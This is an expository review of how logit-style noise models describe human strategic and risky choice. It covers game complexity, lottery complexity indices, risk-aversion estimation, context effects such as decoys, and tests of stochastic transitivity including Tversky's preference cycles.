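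The best-fitting τ also varied between games, and was higher when one action looked like an obvious choice. This complicates the idea that a level is a trait of the person. Georganas, Healy and Weber note that if it were, someone's level in one game would help predict how they play others. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite several experiments in which people's apparent levels were surprisingly stable, but also think it reasonable that a game's structure would affect how deeply people reason.

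### Noise that varies by game

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested models on a much larger set of games. They generated 1,208 two-by-two games with random payoffs of 1 to 50 points and collected choices from both roles, which gave 2,416 game instances. On the crowdworking site Prolific, 4,673 people in the United States made 93,460 choices. Each person played 20 different games against new opponents and saw no results during play.

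The best predictor in this study was a neural network that estimated directly from the eight payoffs how many people would choose each action. Nash equilibrium reached 22% completeness, while level-1 reasoning with logit noise and risk aversion reached 82% with the same parameters in every game.

The 2024 preprint of the study reports the errors behind such scores. When predicting the share of people who would choose an action, random guessing was typically off by 30 percentage points, the level-1 model by 15 and the network by 9. Even a perfect model would be off by about 7, because only about 39 people played each game instance. Nash equilibrium was off by 40 points, worse than guessing. Its completeness is positive only because Zhu and colleagues calculated it from R² alone, which measures how much of the variation between games the predictions explain. For the other models, they averaged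 the scores from R² and squared error.

Another neural network then set λ for each game from its payoffs. A network also set the precision that players attribute to their opponents. Players still followed the logit rule, but they could be more careful in some games than in others.

| Model, with risk aversion | Same noise in every game | Noise varies by game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 82% | 91% |
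| Level 2, with possible mistakes about opponents' noise | 86% | 96% |
| QRE, with possible mistakes about opponents' noise | 86% | 95% |

The preprint's QRE scores are almost the same as those for level 2, so these games provide little evidence about whether people stop after two steps of reasoning. But this version of QRE lets players misjudge how noisy their opponents are, so it no longer assumes correct beliefs. With a single λ and no other additions, QRE and level 2 both scored 76.5%, slightly below level 1 at 77.5%.

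If λ could take any value in each game, the logit rule could match any split of choices in which the better-looking action was more popular. The 96% is informative because Zhu and colleagues tested the model on games it wasn't trained on, so the network had to learn when people choose carefully from other games. Letting a person's own λ vary mattered more than letting their beliefs about others' noise vary.

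In the fitted level-2 model, players' own precision averaged 9.28, and the precision they attributed to opponents averaged 1.09. Wright and Leyton-Brown also estimated that players attribute lower precision to opponents than they have themselves. The same doubt applies, because a belief that opponents are very noisy can substitute for a belief that some are at level 0.

### What makes a game complex

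Zhu and colleagues next looked for payoff features that could explain why λ varied. They used LASSO regression, which sets the weights of less useful features to zero, and combined the remaining features into an index of game complexity. A higher index means a lower predicted λ and therefore noisier choices.

One of these features is the number of steps of reasoning needed to reach an equilibrium. Another, called excess dissimilarity, measures how much a player has to trade off between columns. In one of the games, action A gives 17 or 30 points, depending on which column the opponent chooses, and B gives 34 or 15. Their averages differ by only 1 point, but B gives 17 more points than A in one column and 15 fewer in the other. If A gave 1 point less than B in both columns, the averages would still differ by 1 point, but the choice would be easy. Games are also simpler when an equilibrium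 gives both players their highest possible payoff.

Some parts of the index may partly reflect the size of the prizes rather than the difficulty of the game. In the preprint, the index gives the most weight to how far the player's top prize exceeds the opponent's, and it also rises with the player's top prize and the variance of the payoffs. All three tend to grow with the player's prizes. If people respond to relative differences in payoffs, λ per point will fall as prizes grow, even when the game is no harder to understand. The full index explains about a third of the variation in λ.

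Response times provide a separate check on the index. People took longer in games with a higher index, with a correlation of 0.21 across games. Zhu and colleagues then ran a preregistered follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, in which the correlation with response time was 0.23. After each choice, participants also said how certain they were that it was their best decision, and their uncertainty had a correlation of 0.24 with the index. These correlations are weak, each corresponding to only 4–6% of the variation between games, but they come from measures that were not used to build the index. In the follow-up, as in the main experiment, choices responded less to differences in expected payoff when the index was high.

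Participants could win a bonus of at most 50 cents, because each point was worth a cent and only one randomly chosen game counted. People might think harder for larger prizes, or about games with more than two actions. Zhu and colleagues also excluded games without an equilibrium in fixed actions, such as matching pennies and Ochs's game. They add that payoffs and other people's intentions are often unclear in real life, whereas their participants could read every payoff from a table.

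All of these results are for first-time play. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* suggests that cognitive hierarchy would probably outperform the logit level-1 model once people have learned from feedback, and Wright and Leyton-Brown think equilibrium models may be more useful in repeated games. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, extend level-k to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by applying the levels to strategies for the whole sequence of rounds instead of to each round separately.

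## How noise changes with stakes and difficulty in individual decisions

A person choosing between two lotteries has no opponent to predict, so researchers can't mistake a wrong belief about an opponent for noise. Lottery choices therefore give a cleaner test of the plain logit model's assumption that each person has a single precision λ. If the assumption holds, how often someone picks the better option depends only on the difference in utility, not on the size of the prizes or the difficulty of the comparison.

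### Three models of error

By the early 1990s, experimenters had many examples of people violating expected utility theory, in which a lottery is worth the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. To compare the theory with its rivals, they needed a model of mistakes. In 1994, David Harless and Colin Camerer pooled many people's choices and assumed the same chance of error in each one. John Hey and Chris Orme fitted each person separately and added a random error to the difference in value between lotteries, much as the logit model does. In 1995, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden argued that preferences themselves vary, so a person might be more risk averse at one moment than the next but always choose correctly given their preferences at the time.

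Suppose someone chooses between a 50% and a 51% chance of winning $10. The second lottery dominates the first, meaning that its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower, and is higher for some amounts. In Harless and Camerer's model, the person errs as often here as on any other pair of lotteries. With logit noise and λ = 1 per dollar, they pick the better lottery only 52% of the time, because it is worth 10 cents more. In Loomes and Sugden's model, they always pick it, because nobody prefers the smaller chance.

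Repeated choices count against the first and third models in their pure forms. With a constant error rate, people would reverse themselves equally often on every pair, but the students in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' study reversed themselves far more often on hard pairs than on easy ones. If only preferences varied, hardly anyone would reverse when one option dominates or nearly dominates the other. But *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) reports reversal rates in such cases of about 5% for phone plans and 16% for lotteries.

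### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

Logit noise has a different problem, and *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) showed that it is very general. In an example from a 2015 draft of the article, a person chooses between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The utility of m dollars is m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), or log m when ω = 1, where ω measures risk aversion. The gamble pays $6.90 on average, so a risk-neutral person (ω = 0) prefers it, but anyone with ω above about 0.19 prefers the $5.

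We would expect the chance of choosing the gamble to fall as ω rises. The second column below gives the logit predictions with λ = 1, and the last two give those of two remedies.

| Risk aversion ω | Noise added to utility | Noise added to ω | Contextual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 59% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 24% | 29% |
| 1 | 23% | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 33% | 3% | 3% |
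| 5 | 44% | under 0.1% | 1% |

With noise added to utility, an extremely risk-averse person takes the gamble twice as often as a moderately risk-averse one, because the utilities get closer together as ω rises. At ω = 0.5 the utilities of $1, $5 and $60 are 2, 4.47 and 15.49, but at ω = 5 they are −0.25, −0.0004 and almost exactly zero. Under the logit rule, the tiny gaps at ω = 5 imply near-indifference, although expected utility theory gives no reason to compare the size of one person's utility numbers with another's. Raising λ for everyone doesn't help, because it multiplies all the gaps by the same factor, so more risk-averse people still gamble more often once ω passes about 0.75.

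Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the problem arises for every pair of gambles in which less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. The result holds for the two most common families of utility functions and for any independent errors with the same distribution, not only Gumbel errors. The problem makes risk aversion hard to estimate, because two people with very different levels of it can take a gamble equally often. In the example, both ω = 0.4 and ω = 1.5 imply taking the gamble 28% of the time. A given pair also limits how high a level of risk aversion a researcher can estimate, and for this utility function that limit falls towards the point of indifference as the prizes grow.

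As a remedy, they recommend a random-parameter model, which adds the noise to ω, as Loomes and Sugden's approach would. The person takes the gamble whenever their momentary ω is below 0.19, so a higher average ω always makes them less likely to take it. (The table uses logistic noise with a precision of 2.) In data from 253 people, the estimate of average risk aversion was 0.66 with the usual model and 0.75 with the random-parameter model. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The same theoretical problem affects many choices between earlier and later payments, but there the two models gave almost identical estimates of impatience. A random-parameter model still needs a separate chance of error, because otherwise it predicts that nobody ever picks a dominated lottery.

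Nathaniel Wilcox's contextual utility keeps the noise on utility but measures the difference relative to the range of prizes on offer:

P(A over B) = σ(λ[EU(A) − EU(B)] / [u(best prize) − u(worst prize)])

EU is expected utility, the best and worst prizes are those across both lotteries, and the table uses λ = 5. The division removes the arbitrary scale of utility. In the example, the gamble's expected utility is always 10% of the way from the worst prize's utility to the best prize's, while the utility of the sure $5 rises from 7% of the way at ω = 0 to nearly 100% at ω = 5. But Apesteguia and Ballester found that contextual utility can fail when the two lotteries have more than three possible prizes between them.

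### Larger prizes

For the utility functions in the example, contextual utility also predicts that choice probabilities don't change when every prize becomes ten times larger, because the utility difference and the utility range grow by the same factor. A plain logit model with utility equal to money instead predicts that choices become much less noisy, but the experiments with rescaled payoffs in games found little support for this.

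In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) compared problems whose options had the same difference in average payout, and found that choices were closer to 50–50 when the amounts were larger. People might take a $3 difference less seriously between $103 and $100 than between $4 and $1, or they might find larger numbers harder to work with.

Another of their experiments favours the second explanation. They asked 1,148 people which lottery would pay more on average if a computer ran it 100,000 times. Each person answered 50 questions and could win $10 for a correct answer to one of them, but never received the lottery prizes. The reward for being right was therefore the same whether the lottery amounts were small or large. A tenfold increase in those amounts still raised the predicted error rate by about 8 percentage points, with the other features held fixed. Precision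 per dollar seems to fall as the amounts grow, even when the reward for a correct answer stays the same. The experiment does not test whether people concentrate harder when they can win more.

### Difficult comparisons

Enke and Shubatt used the same task to find out what makes a lottery choice difficult. Because each of the 2,220 problems had a right answer, they could count errors without knowing anyone's taste for risk. The average error rate was 27%. They then combined a few features that predicted errors into an index of complexity, which is a problem's predicted error rate.

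The most important feature was excess dissimilarity, which also appears in Zhu and colleagues' index of game complexity. It is the average absolute gap between two lotteries' outcomes, lined up from worst to best, minus the difference in their average payouts. For example, lottery A pays $8 with probability 0.75 and $52 otherwise, and lottery B pays $26 for certain. B is $18 better three quarters of the time and $26 worse the rest of the time, so the average gap is $20. B's average payout is $7 higher, so the excess dissimilarity is $13.

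That pair is the last of four examples below. In each, B pays about $7 more than A on average. The final column gives the λ at which the logit rule would produce the observed choices if utility equalled money.

| Lottery A | Lottery B | Excess dissimilarity | Chose A | Implied λ per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$21 (25%), $0.50 (37.5%), $1.50 (37.5%) | $2 for certain | 0 | 4% | 0.49 |
| $18 (99%), $33 (1%) | $25 for certain | 0.2 | 9% | 0.34 |
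| −$2 (95%), $28 (5%) | $1 (75%), $22 (25%) | 0.6 | 16% | 0.25 |
| $8 (75%), $52 (25%) | $26 for certain | 13 | 42% | 0.05 |

The implied λ falls by a factor of about ten between the first row and the last. Risk aversion can't explain the last row, because B is both safer and better on average.

Enke and Shubatt picked these examples to illustrate the point, but they also tested the index on about a million ordinary choices, in which people chose the lottery they wanted. Almost all came from a dataset that Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in *Science* in 2021, with over 10,000 lottery pairs. Each participant answered about 13 problems five times each, with the repeats in direct succession. Between the simplest and most complex problems, the share of people who changed their answer at least once rose by 35 percentage points. The index explained 30% of the variation in this share across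 problems, while the difference in value, estimated with prospect theory, explained 3%. (Prospect theory is the best-known alternative to expected utility. It gives losses extra weight and distorts probabilities.)

This seems to clash with Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' finding that consistency rises strongly with the utility gap. The choice of problems may explain much of the difference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used a mix of hard and easy pairs, which makes the effect of the gap easy to see, whereas Peterson and colleagues generated their problems more or less at random. Repeating a problem immediately could also have affected the reversals, since people can remember and repeat their last answer or deliberately mix their answers. Still, the index also predicted how often people chose the option that prospect theory rated lower better than the value gap did (36% of the variation against 20%),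 and that comparison doesn't depend on reversals.

The logit rule can fit all this if λ varies with the problem. Enke and Shubatt add one parameter to the model by letting λ depend on a related index of difficulty that leaves out the value gap.

| Model of utility | Variation explained, constant λ | Variation explained, λ varies with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payout | 46% | 60% |
| Prospect theory | 58% | 69% |

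Letting the noise vary improved the simplest model slightly more than replacing that model with prospect theory did. With a constant λ, prospect theory predicted near-unanimous choice too rarely in simple problems and too often in complex ones.

### Tradeoffs

Shubatt and Yang propose a single explanation for difficulty across several kinds of choice. A comparison is hard when it involves large tradeoffs, and the chance of choosing x over y depends on

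(value of x − value of y) / (distance between x and y)

For products with several features, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in value across features. If one option is at least as good on every feature, the ratio is 1 or −1. The more the advantages on one side offset those on the other, the closer the ratio is to zero. For lotteries, the distance is the average gap in utility between the lined-up outcomes. With utility equal to money, the absolute values of the ratios in the four examples above are 1, 0.98, 0.92 and 0.35.

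One illustration compares phone plans. Plan y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte, plan x costs $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte, and plan x′ costs $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte. Someone who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month would pay about $50 on either x or x′, and $61 on y. A plain logit model would therefore predict the same error rate for x versus y as for x′ versus y. But the first comparison has a ratio of 0.99, because x's monthly fee is only 5 cents higher than y's and its data charges are over $11 lower. The second has a ratio of 0.21.

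Participants in two experiments were asked to choose the cheapest phone plan for a customer with known data use, or to choose between payments at different dates. Each person made 50 choices, including 10 repeats, for a total of over 66,000 choices. For phone plans, the reversal rate rose from around 5% when one plan nearly dominated the other to more than four times that when the tradeoffs were largest. For lotteries, mostly from Peterson and colleagues' data, it rose from 16% to nearly 30%. These patterns barely changed when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in value, so they aren't just the result of options being nearly equal. The model's completeness was 70% for phone plans and over 90% for lotteries and dated payments.

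If utility is proportional to money, multiplying every price or prize by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so Shubatt and Yang's model, like contextual utility, has no built-in effect of stakes. The model also fixes the difficulty of a comparison in advance, so it doesn't allow for people thinking longer when more is at stake, as rational inattention predicts.

### Knowing that one is unsure

People have some idea of which choices they find difficult. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked participants how sure they were that their decision was best for them. Those who were less sure responded less to differences in probability, and their decisions were closer to an intermediate option.

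In one of Enke and Shubatt's experiments, 250 people rated their certainty after choosing between lotteries for themselves. The complexity index explained 24% of the variation in average uncertainty across problems, while the difference in value explained almost none. People can apparently feel quite sure about a choice between options of similar value if the options are easy to compare. But such ratings don't accurately measure error rates. In the task with right answers, participants thought on average that they had an 18% chance of being wrong, but they were actually wrong 27% of the time.

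### Noise, bias or preference?

A tendency to avoid complicated lotteries could look like noise if a researcher only counted departures from the highest average payout. Enke and Shubatt checked for this in their task with right answers, using problems that compared a lottery with a sure payment. People chose complex lotteries less often than simpler ones when the lottery was the right answer and more often when it was the wrong one, and the two effects cancelled out. We would expect this if complexity moved people towards guessing.

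Such noise can still give a false picture of people's preferences. Guessing makes people choose a lottery too rarely when it is better than a sure payment, so they look risk averse, and too often when it is worse, so they look risk seeking. When Enke and Shubatt fitted the utility function m^α to problems where the lottery had the higher average payout, they estimated α at 0.77, a typical degree of risk aversion. When the lottery had the lower average payout, they estimated 1.04, or slight risk seeking. Most experiments use the first kind of problem, so they may overstate how much people dislike small risks.

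Difficulty can produce a consistent bias when people name a price instead of choosing. Most people prefer a 94% chance of $4.75 to a 19% chance of $23.50, yet they put a higher price on the second lottery. Shubatt and Yang suggest that people who are unsure what a lottery is worth price it closer to the middle of the possible prices, which is about $2.40 for the first lottery and $11.75 for the second. In their experiments, the overall reversal disappeared when people valued each lottery as a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of as a sum of money. A stable taste for risk can't easily explain that. The plain logit model can't explain it either, because its errors make people less consistent but don't favour one lottery in choices and the other in prices.

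In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) asked which principles of rational choice people violate most, without assuming a utility function or error distribution. Each of 168 students divided 50 different budgets among three assets. One of three equally likely events would occur, and each asset paid out in only one of them. A student who bought more of an expensive asset than of a cheaper one violated dominance, because swapping the two amounts would have given the same chance of each payout for less money.

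Dembo and colleagues measured violations by how much they would have to shrink the budgets to make a student's choices consistent. Fitting the choices to a consistent ordering of options that respects dominance required an average reduction of 12.5%. Fitting them to expected utility as well required only another 2.3 percentage points. This extra reduction measures violations of the independence axiom, which holds that a preference between two lotteries shouldn't change when both are mixed in the same way with a third. The first reduction was larger than the extra one for 85% of the students.

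This is a problem for modern prospect theory and similar theories, which relax independence but keep ordering and dominance. Expected utility with noise fits the pattern better, since random errors can produce violations of all three principles. But the test can't show that the errors were random, let alone logistic. A student who followed a simple rule that ignored some of the prices could also violate dominance, and would do so predictably.

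Georgalos and Nabil (2025), in *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion*, reanalysed choices between lotteries, some with very many possible outcomes. For most participants, a model in which people draw on a set of simple rules predicted new choices better than models that weigh up every outcome. An apparently low λ on a complicated problem may therefore result from a person switching to a different method.

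Models trained on large datasets can learn such regularities without a researcher specifying them. In their *Science* paper, Peterson and colleagues found that neural networks that processed both lotteries together predicted choices better than networks that valued each one separately. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model trained further on over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models in nearly all the experiments. Some of the variation counted as noise in those simpler models must therefore be predictable, though Centaur doesn't provide a separate utility and λ that would explain why.

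## Added options and preference cycles

The logit rule assumes that each option's utility does not depend on the alternatives, though Peterson and colleagues' results with lotteries already call this into question. This assumption has two testable consequences. Adding an option should not change the odds between the others, and choices between pairs should be consistent with a single utility scale.

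### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The logit probabilities of A and B have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

P(A)/P(B) = exp(λu(A)) / exp(λu(B)) = exp(λ[u(A) − u(B)])

The odds of choosing A over B are therefore the same whatever else is on offer, which is the IIA property. Evidence against IIA thus counts against the logit rule, whatever the utilities and λ. Conversely, Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues note in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* that choices fit a logit model if they satisfy IIA and every option has some chance of being chosen.

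The economist Gerard Debreu objected to IIA in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In his example, a person choosing between a recording of a Debussy quartet and one of a Beethoven symphony is then offered a second recording of the same symphony. McFadden later used buses to make the same point. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Someone who doesn't care about colour should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. But all three options have the same utility, so the logit rule gives each a probability of one third at any λ. With ten colours of bus, the rule would predict driving only 9% of the time.

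IIA can also fail for a group whose members all obey it. Suppose half of commuters prefer the car to any one bus by odds of 9 to 1, and the other half prefer any one bus to the car by the same odds. The group splits evenly between the car and the red bus. When the blue bus is added, the first half drive 82% of the time and the second half 5%, so the overall share of driving is 44%, above the 33% that IIA implies for the group.

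### Similar options, compromises and decoys

Experimenters have focused on three ways a new option changes the odds between existing ones. The first is the similarity effect, in which a new option takes more share from an option it resembles than from one it doesn't, as with the two buses. Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, credit this effect to a 1972 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky.

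In 1989, Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular relative to another when a new option puts it in the middle of the range. In a well-known 1992 example from Simonson and Tversky, people split evenly between two Minolta cameras costing about $170 and $240. When another group could also choose a $470 model, 22% picked the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Under IIA, the two cheaper cameras would have kept equal shares, about 39% each.

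The attraction effect, or decoy effect, is harder to explain. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported it in 1982. It involves adding an option, the decoy, that is clearly worse than one existing option (the target) but not clearly worse than the other (the competitor). Few people choose the decoy, yet the target's share rises.

No random utility model allows this. If the target has the highest total of utility and error in the larger set, it also has the highest total once the decoy is gone, so removing the decoy can't make the target less popular. This property is called regularity, and it also holds for any mixture of people who each satisfy it. The similarity and compromise effects can occur without violating regularity, because they concern the odds between options. (The middle camera's share did rise from 50% to 57%, but with roughly 100 people in each group that could easily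 be chance.)

### Do decoys work outside numerical displays?

The decoy effect can be large. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) asked people to choose between a safe gamble and a risky one. Some people also saw a decoy slightly worse than the risky gamble. In one version, the safe gamble was a 73% chance of $12, the risky gamble was a 28% chance of $33, and the decoy was a 28% chance of $30. Some participants saw the probabilities as numbers, and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel.

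| Risky gamble's prize | Display of probability | Chose it, no decoy | Chose it, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $516 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| $516 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| $33 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| $33 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy nearly doubled the risky gamble's share when the probabilities were shown as numbers, but had almost no effect when they were shown as wheels. Frederick and colleagues suggest that numbers make it easier to compare rates of exchange. Suppose one car gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, a second gets 35 and costs $35,000, and a third gets 36 and costs $42,000. Moving from the first to the second costs $1,000 per extra mile per gallon, and moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, so the second looks like a bargain.

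They also ran 19 studies with more natural options, such as drinks to taste, fruit and hotel rooms shown in photographs. The target's share rose in only three of these, by at most 5 percentage points, and fell in 14. Some of the falls occurred because a few people chose the decoy, but the target's share also fell relative to the competitor's in most of the studies. In the only clearly significant change, adding a bottle of "Duck Fart Spring Water" reduced the share of the target, Volvic Spring Water, from 70% to 52%.

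Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect appears only if people notice that the decoy is worse and don't already have a strong preference between the other options. A failure to notice that the decoy was worse probably doesn't explain the results with wheels, because participants rarely chose the decoy there either.

Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022), in *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, found that a decoy reduced the target's share relative to the competitor's, the opposite of a decoy effect. Their 55 participants chose among lotteries with two equally likely prizes, shown as partly filled bars. In another session, they judged which pair of bars was fullest overall. The decoy hurt the target in both tasks. Eye tracking showed that this happened less when people made more comparisons within an attribute, such as one prize across the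 lotteries. That fits the idea that a decoy helps the target only if the display encourages such comparisons.

Cai and Pleskac's 2023 meta-analysis, *Where are the context effects?*, covered 23 papers and 29,538 observations. All three effects reliably changed the relative shares of the existing options, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly raised an option's absolute share. So the evidence against IIA is much stronger than the evidence against regularity. However, almost all the studies used the same arrangement of attributes, and the effects depend on the arrangement. Davis-Stober and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment that tested all the conditions random utility imposes on choices from every subset of a set of options. It found strong evidence against random utility for only four of 141 people.

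### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Users of the Bradley-Terry model usually fit it to pairs, so they may never see the effect of a third option. But they still assume that every option has a place on one scale, which restricts how choices between different pairs fit together. Suppose people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. There are three versions of stochastic transitivity:

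- Weak: they choose A over C at least half the time.
- Moderate: they choose A over C at least as often as the smaller of the other two percentages.
- Strong: they choose A over C at least as often as the larger of the two.

If the first two percentages are 70% and 80%, the third must be at least 50% under the weak version, 70% under the moderate one and 80% under the strong one. The Bradley-Terry model predicts about 90%.

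Any model that applies an increasing link function to a difference in scores implies strong transitivity. Let P(A over B) = F(s(A) − s(B)), where s is the score, F is increasing and F(0) = ½. If people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time, s(A) − s(B) and s(B) − s(C) are both at least zero. Their sum, s(A) − s(C), is therefore at least as large as either. Since F is increasing, P(A over C) is at least as large as both P(A over B) and P(B over C). If observed choices violate strong transitivity, replacing the logistic function with probit or another increasing curve can't make the model fit them.

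The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example in which strong transitivity should fail. A child can't decide between a pony and a bicycle, and chooses each half the time. The child would almost always choose a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one. Strong transitivity then requires the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony almost every time, but a bell is unlikely to make that much difference. The child is more likely to choose the bicycle with the bell slightly more than half the time, which satisfies the moderate version.

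A general random utility model can violate even weak transitivity. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always prefers the nearer meeting place. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday and C, A, B on Friday. The adviser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A on two days out of three each. A student who only counted the choices would see a cycle, although the adviser has a consistent ranking every day.

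Such mixtures of rankings still have to satisfy a different condition, called the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Suppose a second adviser prefers A to B on 90% of days and B to C on 90% of days. Each preference fails on 10% of days, so both hold on at least 80% of days, and an adviser with consistent rankings must also prefer A to C on those days. If the adviser chooses A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of consistent rankings can explain these choices, even though weak transitivity holds.

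### Tversky's cycles

Tversky looked for cycles in people's choices in an experiment he published in 1969. He used five lotteries, from A, a 7/24 chance of $5.00, to E, an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step from A to E lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24. He expected people comparing neighbouring lotteries to ignore the small difference in probability and choose the larger prize, but people comparing A with E to notice the difference in probability and choose E.

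He screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed to show this pattern. These eight then chose between each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reprints one student's choices, which show the cycle clearly.

| Percentage of choices | over B | over C | over D | over E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ($5.00) | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
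| B ($4.75) | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| C ($4.50) | | | 80% | 60% |
| D ($4.25) | | | | 85% |

This student usually chose the larger prize in neighbouring pairs, but chose E over A 85% of the time.

Tversky concluded that five of the eight significantly violated weak transitivity. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in his statistical test, and their corrected test showed only one significant violation. Ranyard and colleagues used more accurate methods and counted three.

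Regenwetter and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that violating weak transitivity doesn't show that anyone ever had a cyclic preference. They tested the triangle inequalities instead and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. The student in the table violated six of the inequalities, but by amounts small enough that chance could explain them. They also repeated the experiment with 18 new students and no screening. One student significantly violated the inequalities on both an updated version of Tversky's lotteries and a second set of cash lotteries, and nobody did on a third set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Chance would produce about this many violations. *Risky decision making* lists two other attempts that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

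But a test may fail to reject transitivity because it has too little data, as Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. The paper proposes a test that starts from the hypothesis that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that weak transitivity holds. Toyoda's simulations use 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, compared with Tversky's 20.

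Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, with full data for 90 people. Their main model sets the log odds of choosing the larger prize to a₀ + a₁d, where d is the number of steps between the lotteries. For the student in the table, the best fit is 2.52 − 0.98d. The predicted rates of choosing the larger prize are 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% at one to four steps, and the observed averages are 81%, 65%, 43% and 15%. The model still uses the logistic function, but its input can't be a difference between two scores. If it were, the log odds for two steps would be the sum of the log odds for each step, so they would be larger than for one step, not smaller.

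For 41 of the 90 people, the best-supported model violated weak transitivity, and for 26 of those it also violated the triangle inequalities. Tversky and one of the later experimenters had selected 13 people because they showed cycles in a screening test. Without those 13, the best-supported model still violated weak transitivity for 31 of 77 people. Ranyard and colleagues also used separate choices to predict who would show cycles. About two thirds of the people they picked did, compared with about 15% of the others. A minority of people therefore seem to have stable cycles on these lotteries, but Tversky designed the lotteries to produce cycles, so the results give little idea of how common cycles are in ordinary choices.

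Strong transitivity fails more often than weak transitivity in the same data. With five lotteries, each person has ten sets of three, which makes 900 sets in total. The observed percentages violated weak transitivity in 127 sets (14%), and either weak transitivity or the triangle inequality in 241 (27%). Strong transitivity implies both conditions, so it must have failed in at least those 241 sets. (It implies the triangle inequality because, when the third probability is at least as large as the larger of the other two, subtracting it from their sum leaves at most the smaller.) Some violations of each kind will have occurred by chance, because each percentage comes from a limited number of choices.

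### Alternatives to the logit rule

Researchers have built several models that relax these assumptions. The table shows what each allows.

| Model | Handles duplicates | New option can raise an old one's share | Transitivity guaranteed for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | No | No | Strong |
| Elimination by aspects | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Nested logit | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Correlated probit | Yes | No | Moderate |
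| Moderate utility | Covers pairs only | Covers pairs only | Moderate |
| Utility that depends on the set | Yes | Yes | None |

Tversky proposed elimination by aspects in 1972. A person picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option is left. If the features "car" and "bus" are equally important, the person drives half the time and otherwise chooses between the two buses, so each bus is chosen a quarter of the time. The model also handles Savage's example. A bicycle with a bell has every feature of the plain bicycle and one more, so it always beats the plain bicycle, but the bell adds little against the pony. The model needs many parameters because any group of options might share a feature. With ten options there are 1,022 possible groups, not counting the whole set.

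Nested logit needs far fewer parameters because the researcher sorts similar options into groups, or nests, in advance. The buses together get the weight

[exp(λu(red)/θ) + exp(λu(blue)/θ)]^θ

where θ is between 0 and 1 and measures how different the buses are. If the car and both buses have a utility of zero, the car's weight is 1 and the buses' combined weight is 2^θ. The share of driving is 33% at θ = 1, which is the plain logit rule, 41% at θ = 0.5, and close to 50% when θ is near zero. IIA still holds within each nest, so the original problem returns if the researcher puts similar options in different nests.

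Correlated probit uses normal errors that can be correlated between any two options. If the errors for the two buses have a correlation of 0.9 and all the errors have the same variance, driving has a 45% share. The researcher doesn't need to choose nests, but ten options have 45 correlations to estimate. Computing the choice probabilities for large sets also usually requires simulation.

Moderate utility models make the difficulty of a comparison explicit:

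P(A over B) = F([u(A) − u(B)] / d(A, B))

Here d is a distance between the options. Shubatt and Yang's model of tradeoffs has this form, and so does correlated probit for pairs, with the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors as the distance. A bicycle with a bell is very close to one without, so a small difference in utility is enough to decide between them. Moderate transitivity follows because the distance from A to C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The utility difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so the ratio for A and C is at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios. But the researcher has to measure or estimate the distances, and the model can't reproduce Tversky's cycles.

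McFadden's universal logit model keeps the logit formula but lets each option's utility depend on the whole set of options offered. It can reproduce any choice probabilities above zero, including those that show decoy effects or cycles, because each utility can be set to the logarithm of the observed probability. The model therefore predicts nothing until researchers restrict how the set affects utility.

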